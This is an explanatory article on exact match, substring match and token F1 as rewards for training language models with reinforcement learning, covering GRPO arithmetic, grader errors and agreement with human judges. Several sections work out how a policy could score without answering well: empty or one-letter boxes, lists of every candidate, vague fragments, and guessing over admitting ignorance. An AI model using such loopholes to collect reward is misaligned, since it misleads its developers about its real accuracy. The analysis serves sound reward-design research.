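# Substring matching and token overlap as correctness rewards for question answering and code

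## How does a string comparison become a training reward?

Substring matching and token overlap score an answer by its text alone. Both compare it with a reference answer, which a dataset stores for each question, often with a list of accepted aliases. Substring matching gives 1 if the reference appears anywhere in the answer and 0 otherwise. Token overlap, usually measured as token F1, gives partial credit for the words the two texts share. A stricter rule, exact match, gives 1 only if the two texts are equal. Researchers long used exact match and F1 to grade question-answering systems. Many now use such rules as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a language model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. A program can score code in a similar way, by comparing a model's patch with a stored patch instead of running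 it.

### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. It assigns a probability to every possible response. In each training step, the policy generates several complete responses, or rollouts, to each question in a batch, and random sampling makes them differ. A program extracts the final answer from each rollout and scores it against the reference. The training software then adjusts the model's weights so that rollouts scoring above the average for their question become more probable and those scoring below it become less probable.

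*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes such a run in detail. The company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model for mathematical, coding and logical problems, for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, so the run scored about 5.3 million responses. Every score came from rules. For mathematics, a rule checked the final answer against the known result, and for competition code, a compiler and a suite of test cases checked the program. Rollouts that kept to the required format earned a second reward of equal weight. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

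Question answering follows the same pattern but is more complicated when the model can use a search engine. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instructs the model to put its reasoning, search queries and final answer between separate pairs of tags. Whenever a query appears, the software stops the model, runs the search, pastes the results into the text and lets the model continue. The rollout ends when the model closes its answer tags or exhausts a fixed budget of actions. The retrieved passages remain in the rollout, but the update skips them because the model did not write them. A program then extracts the text between the answer tags and compares it with the reference by exact match, and the result, 1 or 0, is the whole reward.

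### From score to update

A score of 1 or 0 does not by itself fix the size of the update. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), derives the size from a comparison between rollouts for the same question. Each rollout receives an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here r<sub>i</sub> is the reward of rollout i and G is the number of rollouts in the group. In a group of eight with four correct rollouts, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and each incorrect one has −1. If the software divides by seven instead of eight when computing the standard deviation, the advantages are ±0.94. According to *OR Else* (2026), the estimate depends on this convention as well as on group size and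 reward diversity.

Every token of a rollout receives the same advantage, so a comparison of a few words at the end sets the direction of the update for all the reasoning before it, which in DeepSeek-R1-Zero could run to tens of thousands of tokens. The training objective multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the text's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that sampled it. This favours a higher ratio when the advantage is positive and a lower one when it is negative. To keep the steps small, the objective stops rewarding changes once the ratio leaves a set range around 1, and a penalty grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of the model.

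The same arithmetic gives the advantages for other groups of eight:

| Rollouts with reward 1 | Advantage of each | Advantage of each rollout with reward 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 5 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

When all eight rollouts get the same reward, their advantages are all zero (implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero). This limits what a model can learn from hard questions, since most rollouts on them score 0, as *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) points out. If only one rollout succeeds or only one fails, that rollout is weighted heavily. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes this to the division by the standard deviation, which shrinks when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong.

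### Normalisation and the two kinds of error

Equivalent answers often differ in trivial ways, so the program converts both strings to lower case and removes punctuation, articles and extra spaces before comparing them. This normalisation turns "The Eiffel Tower." and "eiffel tower" into the same string. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a study of search agents, gives the reward if the normalised answer equals any of the normalised references.

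This removes only the simplest differences. *Quasar* (2017), which introduced two question-answering datasets, reports that human testers lost credit for entering "0" where the reference was "zero". A right answer that does not earn the reward is called a false negative, and a wrong answer that does is called a false positive. If the reference is "19 October 1512", the answer "19 October 1521" shares two of its three words, so its token F1 is 0.67 even though the date is nine years off. With partial credit like this, a false positive can earn part of the reward instead of all of it. A procedure that decides whether an answer earns the reward is called a verifier, whether it is a string rule or a second language model.

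Even people who know the answer often fail exact match. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built *SQuAD*, a dataset of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia passages. They scored one crowdworker's answer to each test question against the answers of at least two others. The human answers scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Most mismatches came from including or omitting an inessential phrase, as with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough", rather than from disagreement about the answer.

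Such errors may be tolerable when ranking systems. *Quasar* calls its metrics far from perfect but says that comparisons between systems may still be meaningful. In training, each error directly affects an update, and the table above indicates how large the effect can be. Suppose that no rollout in a group of eight solves a hard question, but the rule accepts one by accident. That rollout receives +2.65, the largest advantage possible in a group of eight with rewards of 1 and 0. If all eight rollouts solve an easy question but one uses a phrasing missing from the alias list, that rollout receives −2.65, although it is as good as the other seven. *DeepSeekMath* notes that the algorithms rely fully on the reward signal, although nobody can guarantee that it is reliable on very complex tasks, and leaves this problem to future work.

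### The marked field and the whole response

A matching rule also needs a defined piece of text to compare. In *ReSearch* (2025), another project on models that search, the reward is the F1 between the reference and the final answer that the model puts in a box. In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a reward of 0 to any rollout that ends without answer tags.

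A substring rule that covers the whole response rewards any mention of the reference, even if the model's final answer is different. A model might consider Lyon, Paris and Marseille in its reasoning and then answer Lyon. If the reference is Paris, a match on the marked field gives 0 and a match on the whole response gives 1. In a search rollout, the match may even come from a retrieved passage that the model never used. Wang and colleagues make use of this in their first training stage, which teaches the model to search by giving a reward of 1 if an accepted answer appears anywhere in the retrieved text. The second stage uses exact match on the final answer.

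Applying the rule only to a marked field creates some false negatives of its own, because a correct answer outside the tags scores 0. The format reward in *DeepSeek-R1* trains the model to use its tags. Jin and colleagues omitted this kind of reward because their model already followed the required structure, and Wan and colleagues found it unnecessary for their agents.

### What a score costs

String rules are attractive mainly because they need few resources. They require no second model on the training cluster, they return the same result every time, and an ordinary processor can compare two short answers in microseconds. At an assumed ten microseconds per answer, one processor core could score 5.3 million short answers, as many as the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run produced, in under a minute. Many question-answering datasets also already contain short answers that can serve as references. Wan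 and colleagues, for example, trained on three existing datasets.

Testing code takes more work than comparing strings. Someone has to write the tests, and the training system has to run every program, so the time needed grows with the number of tests and the running time of the code. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) had a language model write five unit tests for each programming problem and used the share of tests passed as the reward. Each solution therefore needs up to five checks, while a string rule needs one comparison.

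A learned reward model, a neural network that predicts a score, needs training data. For the general-purpose part of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek assembled 66,000 pairs of responses for a helpfulness model and 106,000 prompts with labelled responses for a safety model. It did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them susceptible to reward hacking, in which the policy gains reward through a flaw in the scoring without doing the task better. Retraining them also takes substantial computing power. Even for general tasks, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because of the risk of reward hacking. Jin and colleagues gave similar reasons for avoiding neural reward models.

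A judge model is a general-purpose language model that compares an answer with the reference. It needs no special training, but each rollout requires a call to the model. Wan and colleagues chose a judge that cost one-fifth as much as the model that graded their final tests, and the two models' verdicts matched in 97.62% of cases.

Human graders cost far more, and Wan and colleagues call training with human feedback extremely costly and inefficient. The scale can be roughly estimated from SQuAD, for which Rajpurkar and colleagues paid crowdworkers $9 an hour and recommended a pace of five questions in two minutes, or about six cents an answer. That work was finding answers in a passage, not grading, and the wage dates from 2016. At that rate, 5.3 million responses would take about 35,500 hours and cost some $320,000. Human annotations also contain errors. *DeepSeekMath* reports that about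 20% of the annotations in PRM800K, a carefully labelled mathematics dataset, are wrong.

### From evaluation score to reward

In 2016, Rajpurkar and colleagues used exact match and F1 only to grade the systems they tested on SQuAD. Those systems picked a span of words from a passage, and researchers later usually trained such models on the position of the correct span. Xiong, Zhong and Socher (2017) objected in *DCN+* that this training ignored the text of the answer. If the reference was "the Golden State Warriors team of 2017", the span "Warriors" was also right, but the standard training loss treated it no better than "history".

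They addressed this by using F1 as a reward. They sampled a span, computed its F1, and subtracted the F1 of the span the model would have chosen greedily, by taking the most probable option each time. This baseline serves the same purpose as the group mean in GRPO. With the F1 reward alone, the policy hardly learned because the space of possible answers was too large to explore, so they kept the old position-based loss beside it. The gain from this mixed objective was modest. Without it, exact match on the development set fell from 74.5% to 73.8% and F1 from 83.1% to 82.1%.

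Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, applied the method to news summaries. They built on Ranzato and colleagues (2015), who had trained text generators directly on evaluation metrics, and took the greedy baseline from Rennie and colleagues (2016). Their reward was ROUGE-L, which scores the words that a summary and its reference share in the same order. Training on it raised a related overlap score, ROUGE-1, from 38.30 to 41.16 on a set of CNN and Daily Mail articles. But human raters scored the summaries 4.18 for readability on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 6.76 for the model without reinforcement learning. The most common fault was a series of short, truncated sentences at the end. A model trained on a mixture of the reward and the ordinary training loss scored 7.04 for readability, with a ROUGE-1 of 39.87. Training on ROUGE-2,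 which counts shared pairs of words, produced summaries that almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off abruptly.

These were small recurrent networks, which much larger pretrained models have since replaced. A pretrained language model can already produce plausible answers, which is probably why the reward no longer needs to be combined with a supervised loss. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero without any supervised fine-tuning. Search agents followed within months. In March 2025, *Search-R1* used exact match and *ReSearch* used token F1. For *Search-R1*, Jin and colleagues reported an average relative improvement of 41% over retrieval baselines with a seven-billion-parameter model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) still used GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0. Wan and colleagues list seven earlier projects that trained research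 agents on F1, and they started with F1 themselves before switching to a judge model.

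## Which answers does each matching rule pay for?

Each of the four common matching rules is a short formula, so a reader can work out by hand which correct and incorrect answers it rewards.

### The four formulas

In the formulas below, x is the model's final answer, y is a reference answer and Y is the list of accepted references, all after normalisation. Exact match is then:

$$\mathrm{EM}(x,Y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x=y \text{ for some } y\in Y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

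For substring match, y ⊆ x means that y appears in x as an unbroken run of characters:

$$\mathrm{Sub}(x,Y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y\subseteq x \text{ for some } y\in Y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher*, a project that trained models to use a search engine, call this rule cover exact match. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LoongRL*, a method for training models to reason over long documents, also accept the opposite case, in which the answer is a fragment of the reference:

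$$\mathrm{TwoWay}(x,Y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y\subseteq x \text{ or } x\subseteq y \text{ for some } y\in Y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They apply the rule only to the text the model puts in a box. They think that exact match is too rigid for general questions, whose answers can take many valid forms, and that a judge model would mean running a second model throughout training, which already takes a lot of compute.

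For token F1, suppose the answer has |x| words, the reference has |y| words, and they share m. Precision P is the share of answer words found in the reference, recall R is the share of reference words found in the answer, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$P=\frac{m}{|x|},\qquad R=\frac{m}{|y|},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2m}{|x|+|y|}$$

If the two texts share no words, P and R are both 0 and the harmonic mean is undefined. *BOS Summary* (2026), whose tests include the question-answering dataset QuAC, then sets the score to 0. The fraction on the right gives 0 without a special rule and is the easiest form to compute by hand.

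Papers differ on whether a repeated word counts more than once. Rajpurkar and colleagues, *Quasar*, and *LitSeg* (2026, a study of retrieval from literary texts) compare bags of tokens, which count every repetition. Wan and colleagues and *PiCA* (2026, a training method for search agents) compare sets, which count each word once. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris Paris Paris" scores 0.50 with bags and 1.00 with sets, so a reward based on sets does not penalize repetition. The F1 scores below use bags unless stated otherwise.

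When a question has several accepted references, the usual practice is to score the answer against each one and keep the highest score. This works well when the references are aliases, as in Wan and colleagues' example of a question about the palace where Henry VIII was born, which accepts both "Greenwich Palace" and "Palace of Placentia". *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation* (2024) instead uses the fraction of references that appear in the output. In its example, the references are "Pacific Ocean", "Gulf of California" and "Sea of Cortez", and an output with the first two scores 2/3. But the Sea of Cortez is another name for the Gulf of California, so the output loses a third of the credit even though it names both places. A fraction makes sense when the references are separate parts of one answer, because taking the maximum would give full credit for a single part.

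The names of these rules are also unreliable. *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation* calls its substring fraction "exact match", and *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) calls the two-way rule "Accuracy" and uses it as an evaluation metric. Its example shows why someone might want the second direction. The reference is "The capital of France is Paris", and the model answers "Paris". Exact match and one-way substring match both give 0, while the two-way rule gives 1. Token F1 gives 0.33, because the answer lacks four of the five words that remain in the reference after normalisation.

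### Seven answers to one question

One of the questions that Song and colleagues print asks who was president of the United States in the year that Citibank was founded. The bank dates from 1812 and the reference is "James Madison". The table scores seven possible answers, made up for comparison:

| Answer | Exact match | Substring | Two-way substring | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Madison | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
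| President James Madison | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Madison | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| the fourth president | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| James Monroe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| not James Madison | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| James Madison or James Monroe | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.57 |

A person would accept the first four answers and reject the other three. Exact match accepts one of the four good answers and none of the bad ones. Substring match accepts two good answers and two bad ones. The two-way rule accepts those four and "Madison", a third good answer. Token F1 gives no credit to "the fourth president", which is correct, but gives some to every other answer, including the wrong president. It also scores "not James Madison" above "Madison".

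Any answer that passes exact match also passes substring match, and any answer that passes substring match also passes the two-way rule. Switching to a looser all-or-nothing rule can therefore only add rewards, for both correct and wrong answers that the stricter rule rejected. How many of each gain a reward depends on the dataset's questions and on how the model phrases its answers.

Token F1 does not fit into this ranking because it ignores word order. One benchmark question that Wan and colleagues reproduce has the reference answer "Benin and Madagascar". The answer "Madagascar and Benin" is equally correct and has an F1 of 1, but it fails the other three rules.

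### Wrong answers that score

Negated answers earn credit because a string rule treats "not" as one more word. Adding "not" to an otherwise perfect answer of n words gives a token F1 of 2n/(2n + 1), which is 0.67 for one word, 0.80 for two and 0.95 for ten. Adding "President" lowers the score by the same amount, so token F1 cannot separate a harmless title from a word that reverses the meaning. Two-way substring match also gives "guilty" full credit when the reference is "not guilty", because the answer is contained in the reference. One-way substring match rejects that answer but accepts "not guilty" when the reference is "guilty".

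Wrong names and dates are a problem mainly for token F1. An answer that replaces one word of an n-word reference with a wrong one scores (n − 1)/n, so the same error gets more credit when the reference is longer. The score is 0.50 for "James Monroe", 0.67 for a three-word date and 0.90 for a ten-word phrase, although the wrong word may be the only one the question was about.

Wan and colleagues compared F1 with a judge model's verdicts on 1,176 question-answer pairs and list cases of this kind. Their agent gave a composer's birthday as "June 3, 1943" instead of "2 June 1943", a director's as "June 16, 1909" instead of "June 16, 1911", and an illustrator's name as "Laurel McGraw Wagner" instead of "Lauren McGraw Wagner". Each answer had an F1 score of 0.67. The agent scored 1.00 on another question for answering ℤ<sub>2</sub>, the integers modulo 2, when the reference was 2ℤ, the even integers.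 Both contain the same symbols, and F1 ignores their arrangement. Exact match and both substring rules reject the two wrong dates and the wrong name.

Under GRPO, a wrong name that earns half credit can be reinforced as strongly as the right name if the group contains no better answer. The advantage formula divides by the group's standard deviation, so multiplying every reward in a group by the same positive number leaves the advantages unchanged. Suppose the right answer is "James Madison", seven of eight rollouts score 0, and the eighth answers "James Monroe". Its reward of 0.50 becomes an advantage of +2.65, the same as "James Madison" would have received in its place. If four rollouts answer "James Madison" and four answer "James Monroe", the advantages are +1 and −1, and the update favours the right name. Half credit therefore misleads training most on hard questions, where no rollout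 is right.

### Right answers that fail

The answer "the fourth president" fails because it shares no text with the reference after normalisation removes "the". No string rule can match it unless it is on the alias list. Wan and colleagues found the same failure in short, ordinary answers. Their agent scored an F1 of 0 for "Second" where the reference was "2", for "Autocrat" where it was "one person", and for "Trojans" where it was "the Trojan side". Exact match and both substring rules also give 0 in each case.

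Some failures depend on how the scoring program handles punctuation. Wan and colleagues list "56,000" as scoring 0 against the reference "56000". A program that replaces the comma with a space gives that result, because it splits the answer into "56" and "000", and neither matches the reference. If the program deletes the comma instead, the two strings become identical and F1 is 1. However, deleting punctuation also turns "3.5" into "35", so exact match will treat those two answers as the same.

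Substring match requires the reference to appear unbroken in the answer. If the reference is "George Bush", the answer "George W. Bush" fails because the initial separates the two names, while F1 gives it 0.80. A date with the day and month in a different order fails for the same reason. The two-way rule doesn't change these results, since neither string contains the other.

Token F1 creates a less visible kind of false negative. An answer such as "President James Madison" scores 0.80 when the reference is "James Madison", which looks close to full credit. But if four rollouts in a group give the longer answer and the other four match the reference, the longer answers receive an advantage of −1 and the shorter ones +1. The update pushes down a correct answer as hard as it would push down a wrong one in an evenly split group. Once all rollouts are correct, the reward in effect trains wording,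 which may be acceptable, or even useful, if the designer wants answers in the reference's style.

Substring match doesn't penalize extra words. A correct two-word name and a 40-word sentence containing it both get a reward of 1, while the sentence has a token F1 of 4/42, or about 0.10.

### Matches inside words and numbers

Because the substring rules compare characters, a reference can also appear inside an unrelated word or number. If the reference is "12", the answer "1812" contains it and gets full credit. If the reference is "no", the answer "I do not know" gets full credit because both "not" and "know" contain "no", even though the model has admitted that it doesn't know the answer. The risk is greatest for short references such as small numbers, initials, chemical symbols and the letters of multiple-choice options. Exact match and token F1 give 0 in both examples.

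A program can avoid these accidents by requiring the match to begin and end at word boundaries. It will still accept "yes, there is no doubt" for the reference "no", because the word appears in the answer. The requirement also rejects a few correct answers that character matching accepts by luck. Wan and colleagues' list of F1 failures includes the answer "Boycott" for the reference "their nations boycotted games". A two-way character match accepts it because "boycotted" begins with "boycott", but a whole-word match rejects it.

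The second direction of the two-way rule opens a much larger loophole. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues write the formula, it accepts any substring of the reference, however short, including an empty string. An empty string is a substring of every string, so an empty box scores 1 on every question. The single letter "m" scores 1 whenever the reference contains an m, as "James Madison" does. The digit "1" scores 1 when the reference is any year from 1000 to 1999. A program that removes articles would turn the answer "a" into an empty string, which would then match every reference.

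These are consequences of the formula, and no one has reported them in a trained model. An implementation may well reject an empty box before comparing answers, and a policy that starts out giving sensible answers may never produce a single letter. But a single letter would receive the same reward as the full name, so the formula itself would not discourage it.

### The best answer for an unsure model

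A model that is unsure of the answer can name one candidate or list several. The matching rule determines which scores higher on average.

The same problem arises for classifiers, programs that assign an item to one of several classes. del Coz, Díez and Bahamonde (2009), in *Learning Nondeterministic Classifiers*, allowed a classifier to predict more than one class and scored it with measures from information retrieval. Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification*, put such scores into a general form. A list of k candidates earns g(k) if it includes the right one and 0 if it does not. If C is the probability that the list includes the right one, the expected score is

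$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score}]=g(k)\cdot C$$

For a list of length k, g(k) is fixed and only C can vary, so the best list contains the k most probable candidates. The only remaining choice is k.

Exact match gives 1 for a single correct answer and 0 for a list of two or more, so g(1) = 1 and g(k) = 0 for k > 1. Giving only the most likely candidate therefore earns the highest expected reward.

For substring match, g(k) is always 1 because longer lists aren't penalized. The expected reward is therefore C, and every further candidate with any chance of being right raises it, so the best answer lists as many candidates as the length limit allows. For some questions, this guarantees the reward. "Yes or no" contains the reference to every yes-or-no question, and a list of every year in a century contains the answer to any question that asks for a year in that century. This score is called recall in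 information retrieval, and Mortier and colleagues consider it of little use for judging lists because it doesn't penalize length.

For token F1, suppose that all the candidates have w words and share none with each other. A list of k candidates then has kw words, and if it includes the right one it shares w words with the reference:

$$F_1=\frac{2w}{kw+w}=\frac{2}{k+1}$$

The length of the candidates cancels out, and the expected score is

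$$\mathbb{E}[F_1]=\frac{2C}{k+1}$$

A single candidate with probability p<sub>1</sub> has an expected score of p<sub>1</sub>. Adding a second with probability p<sub>2</sub> changes this to 2(p<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub>)/3, which is higher when 2p<sub>2</sub> is greater than p<sub>1</sub>. A second candidate therefore pays if it is more than half as likely as the first. Two examples show both outcomes:

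| Probabilities | Answer | Exact match | Substring | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.30 | the first | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 and 0.30 | both | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 and 0.15 | the first | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 and 0.15 | both | 0 | 0.55 | 0.37 |

The same reasoning covers longer lists. Adding a candidate with probability p to a list of k raises the expected F1 when

$$p>\frac{C}{k+1}$$

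The right-hand side is half of the list's current expected F1. With two candidates at 0.30 each, the expected score is 0.40, so adding a third candidate raises that score if its probability exceeds 0.20. A candidate at 0.25 raises it to 0.425, and one at 0.15 lowers it to 0.375. Since the candidates are in order of probability, a model can stop at the first one that fails this test. Mortier and colleagues prove that the same stopping rule works for a wider family of scores.

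*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) derives the general form of this threshold for classifiers that decide which labels to attach to an item. If the probabilities are accurate, the classifier should include a label when its probability is at least half of the best F1 it can achieve. The paper also shows that a classifier with no information, which gives every item the same probability, maximises its expected F1 by attaching the label to every item. The formula above gives the same result for a model with no information. With ten equally likely candidates, the expected score is 0.10 for naming one and 2/11, or 0.18, for naming all ten.

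Whether rewarding longer lists is a fault depends on the task. Mortier and colleagues hold that a good score must give some reward for longer lists, and their example is a doctor who is better served by a short list of possible diseases than by one uncertain diagnosis. Lipton and colleagues describe a less welcome result in the tagging of medical articles. If a classifier has lost the information needed to predict rare labels, its best strategy under one form of F1 is to assign them frequently. A factual question with one short answer is closer to the second case, because a user who asks for a name gains little from ten of them. Rewarding the list also hides how often the model knows the answer.

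### Commas, shared words and vague answers

The threshold of one half applies when a list contains only the candidates. "Madison, Monroe" qualifies because normalisation removes commas, but the word "or" counts towards the length of the answer. If "or" joins two one-word candidates, the answer has three words and a correct list scores 0.50 instead of 0.67. Listing both then has an expected score of (p<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub>)/2, which cannot exceed p<sub>1</sub>, the probability of the likelier candidate. With two-word candidates, listing both raises the expected score only if the second is more than three-quarters as likely as the first. As candidates get longer, "or" has less effect on the score and the threshold approaches one half. Token F1 therefore gives bare lists separated by commas higher scores than hedges in natural English.

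On a yes-or-no question, the answer "yes, no" gets an F1 of 0.67 whichever is right, so a single answer has a higher expected score only if the model is more than two-thirds sure of it. "Yes or no" gets 0.50, the same as the average score from guessing at random.

When candidate answers share words, the answer with the highest expected F1 can be one that matches none of them. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.5 each to "James Madison" and "James Monroe". Either name has an expected F1 of 0.75, because even the wrong one scores 0.50 for "James". The answer "James Madison Monroe" shares two of its three words with either reference, so it scores 0.80 in both cases. With four equally likely presidents called James (Madison, Monroe, Polk and Buchanan), a full name has an expected F1 of 0.625, while "James" always scores 0.67.

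F1 can also reward leaving out a detail. Take the composer born on 2 June 1943, and suppose a model is sure to get the month and year right but might get the day wrong. "June 1943" has an F1 of 0.80. A full date scores 1 if the day is right and 0.67 if it is wrong, so including the day raises the expected score only if the day is more than 40% likely to be right. This is half of 0.80, which matches the threshold of Lipton and colleagues. Here the reward encourages something close to honesty, because the model leaves out a day that would probably be wrong, but in the example of the four presidents the same arithmetic produces a useless answer.

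The two-way substring rule also rewards fragments of the correct answer. "June 1943" scores 1 when the answer is "2 June 1943", and "James" scores 1 for all four presidents. An unsure model can therefore get the reward either by listing every candidate or by giving only the part the candidates share. One-way substring match gives 1 for the list but 0 for the fragment.

All of these answers have the highest expected reward, but training may not produce them. A policy can only learn from answers it samples, and it may rarely sample a bare list of names. However, Song and colleagues did see long answers with extraneous information when they trained on substring match.

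### A wrong answer and no answer

An answer that shares no text with the reference scores 0 under all four rules, except that the empty string scores 1 under the two-way rule. "I do not know" also scores 0, apart from accidental matches such as the one with "no". If a model gives an answer that has a 5% chance of being correct, its expected reward is at least 0.05, compared with 0 for admitting ignorance, so it has an incentive to guess however unsure it is. Token F1 strengthens this incentive because even a wrong guess may share a first name or a year with the reference.

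Changing the two reward values does not make "I do not know" score better than a wrong answer. Song and colleagues tested exact match and substring match as rewards, with +1 for a match and −1 for anything else, so "I do not know" and a wrong answer both receive −1. Under GRPO, replacing 1 and 0 with +1 and −1 would have no effect, because both pairs produce the same advantages. The main reward in *R1-Searcher* combines F1 with a penalty of 2 for a response in the wrong format, which includes one without a marked answer. A response that leaves out the answer field therefore scores lower than one that fills it with a wrong name.

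Some evaluations give credit for abstaining. QuAC includes questions that the source text cannot answer, which its annotators mark as unanswerable. According to *BOS Summary*, a question counts as unanswerable if at least half of its references are marked that way, and the model must then abstain to receive credit. For other questions, the program removes those marks before scoring. If u is the probability that a question is unanswerable and p is the probability that the model's best candidate is right, abstaining has an expected exact-match score of u and guessing has one of p, so abstaining is the better choice when u is greater than p. This rewards a model for identifying questions that the text cannot answer. If the text does contain an answer but the model cannot find it, abstaining still earns 0, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score.

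## How well do the rules agree with human judges?

The formulas show which mistakes a matching rule can make, but not how often it makes them on real answers. To measure that, several research groups have had people judge the answers of question-answering systems and compared the verdicts with the rules' scores.

### Right answers that exact match rejects

In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) tested twelve systems on 301 questions from NQ-open, a benchmark of real search queries. Ten of the systems looked up passages in Wikipedia. The other two were versions of OpenAI's language model InstructGPT, which answered without looking anything up. One of them was first given 64 example questions with answers. Together the systems gave 1,490 different answers. Two annotators judged each answer using a search engine,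 without knowing which system had produced it. They disagreed on 13.6% of the answers, and a third annotator settled those cases.

Exact match underrated all twelve systems, by 24 percentage points on average. These are the scores of five of them, in percent:

| System | Exact match | Token F1 | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6 | 27.5 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9 | 50.5 | 75.8 |
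| DPR | 45.9 | 52.3 | 58.8 |
| FiD-KD | 50.8 | 61.2 | 73.1 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 62.6 | 73.1 |

The ten retrieval systems gained between 13 and 22 points under human judgement. InstructGPT gained 42 points with examples and 59 without, largely because it tended to answer in long statements. The version with examples rose from eleventh place to first, and the version without them rose from last to joint fourth. Kendall's tau compares two rankings on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders). It was only 0.23 between exact match and human judgement, and 0.37 between F1 and human judgement.

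Kamalloo and colleagues then sorted the 493 answers that people accepted and exact match rejected. The main groups were:

| Reason for the mismatch | Share | Example (reference / answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning in other words | 50.3% | "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" / "B. R. Ambedkar" |
| Question with many possible answers | 20.6% | a government monopoly in the US / "the United States Postal Service", missing from the references |
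| Different level of detail | 15.0% | "1960" / "July 4, 1960" |
| Ambiguous question or wrong reference | 14% | largest ethnic group in Mexico: "K'iche'" / "Mestizos" |

A looser rule would accept only some of these answers. In 10.1% of the failures, the answer was a sentence containing the reference, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" for "1995". Substring match accepts those. In another 11.4%, the answer was a slightly longer or shorter version of the same phrase, which the two-way rule usually accepts. An answer missing from the references, like the Postal Service, still fails.

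The study was not designed to find the opposite error, in which a wrong answer gets credit. Kamalloo and colleagues added the answers their annotators accepted to the reference list and recomputed each system's accuracy. As they describe the procedure, they removed nothing from the list, so a system's score could not fall. A system that repeated the wrong reference "K'iche'" would have kept its credit.

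A second test in the same paper suggests that better references can make matching much less strict. The references for the 444 CuratedTREC questions are patterns, which can cover several spellings and word orders. Seven of the systems answered these questions, and pattern matching scored them an average of 9.9 points too low. The questions differ from those in NQ-open, so the two gaps are only roughly comparable.

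### Two error rates behind one figure

An agreement rate does not distinguish between rejecting a right answer and accepting a wrong one. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives enough detail to separate the two errors. Its dataset, EVOUNA, contains five systems' answers to 3,020 questions from Natural Questions, the source of NQ-open, and 1,938 from the quiz dataset TriviaQA. The researchers used exact match to score DPR+FiD, which retrieves passages and gives short answers. The answers from GPT-3.5, ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Bing Chat were too long for exact match, so the researchers used substring match on the whole response. They also judged all the answers themselves, and a second person's verdicts on the Natural Questions answers matched theirs in about 96% of cases.

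Across the five systems, the rules agreed with the human verdicts on about 84% of the Natural Questions answers. They rejected about 20% of the right answers but accepted only about 4% of the wrong ones. The following table gives the same two rates for each system, calculated from the precision, recall and accuracy in the paper:

| System | Rule | Natural Questions: right answers rejected | Natural Questions: wrong answers accepted | TriviaQA: right answers rejected | TriviaQA: wrong answers accepted |
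|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR+FiD | exact match | 15% | 1% | 10% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | substring | 23% | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | substring | 24% | 9% | 9% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-4 | substring | 22% | 1% | 9% | 4% |
| Bing Chat | substring | 20% | 8% | 10% | 10% |

For ChatGPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, for example, the rule accepted 57.9% of the answers, and 4% of those were wrong. So 2.3 of every 100 answers were wrong but accepted. Human judges rejected 27 of every 100, so the rule accepted about 9% of the answers they judged wrong.

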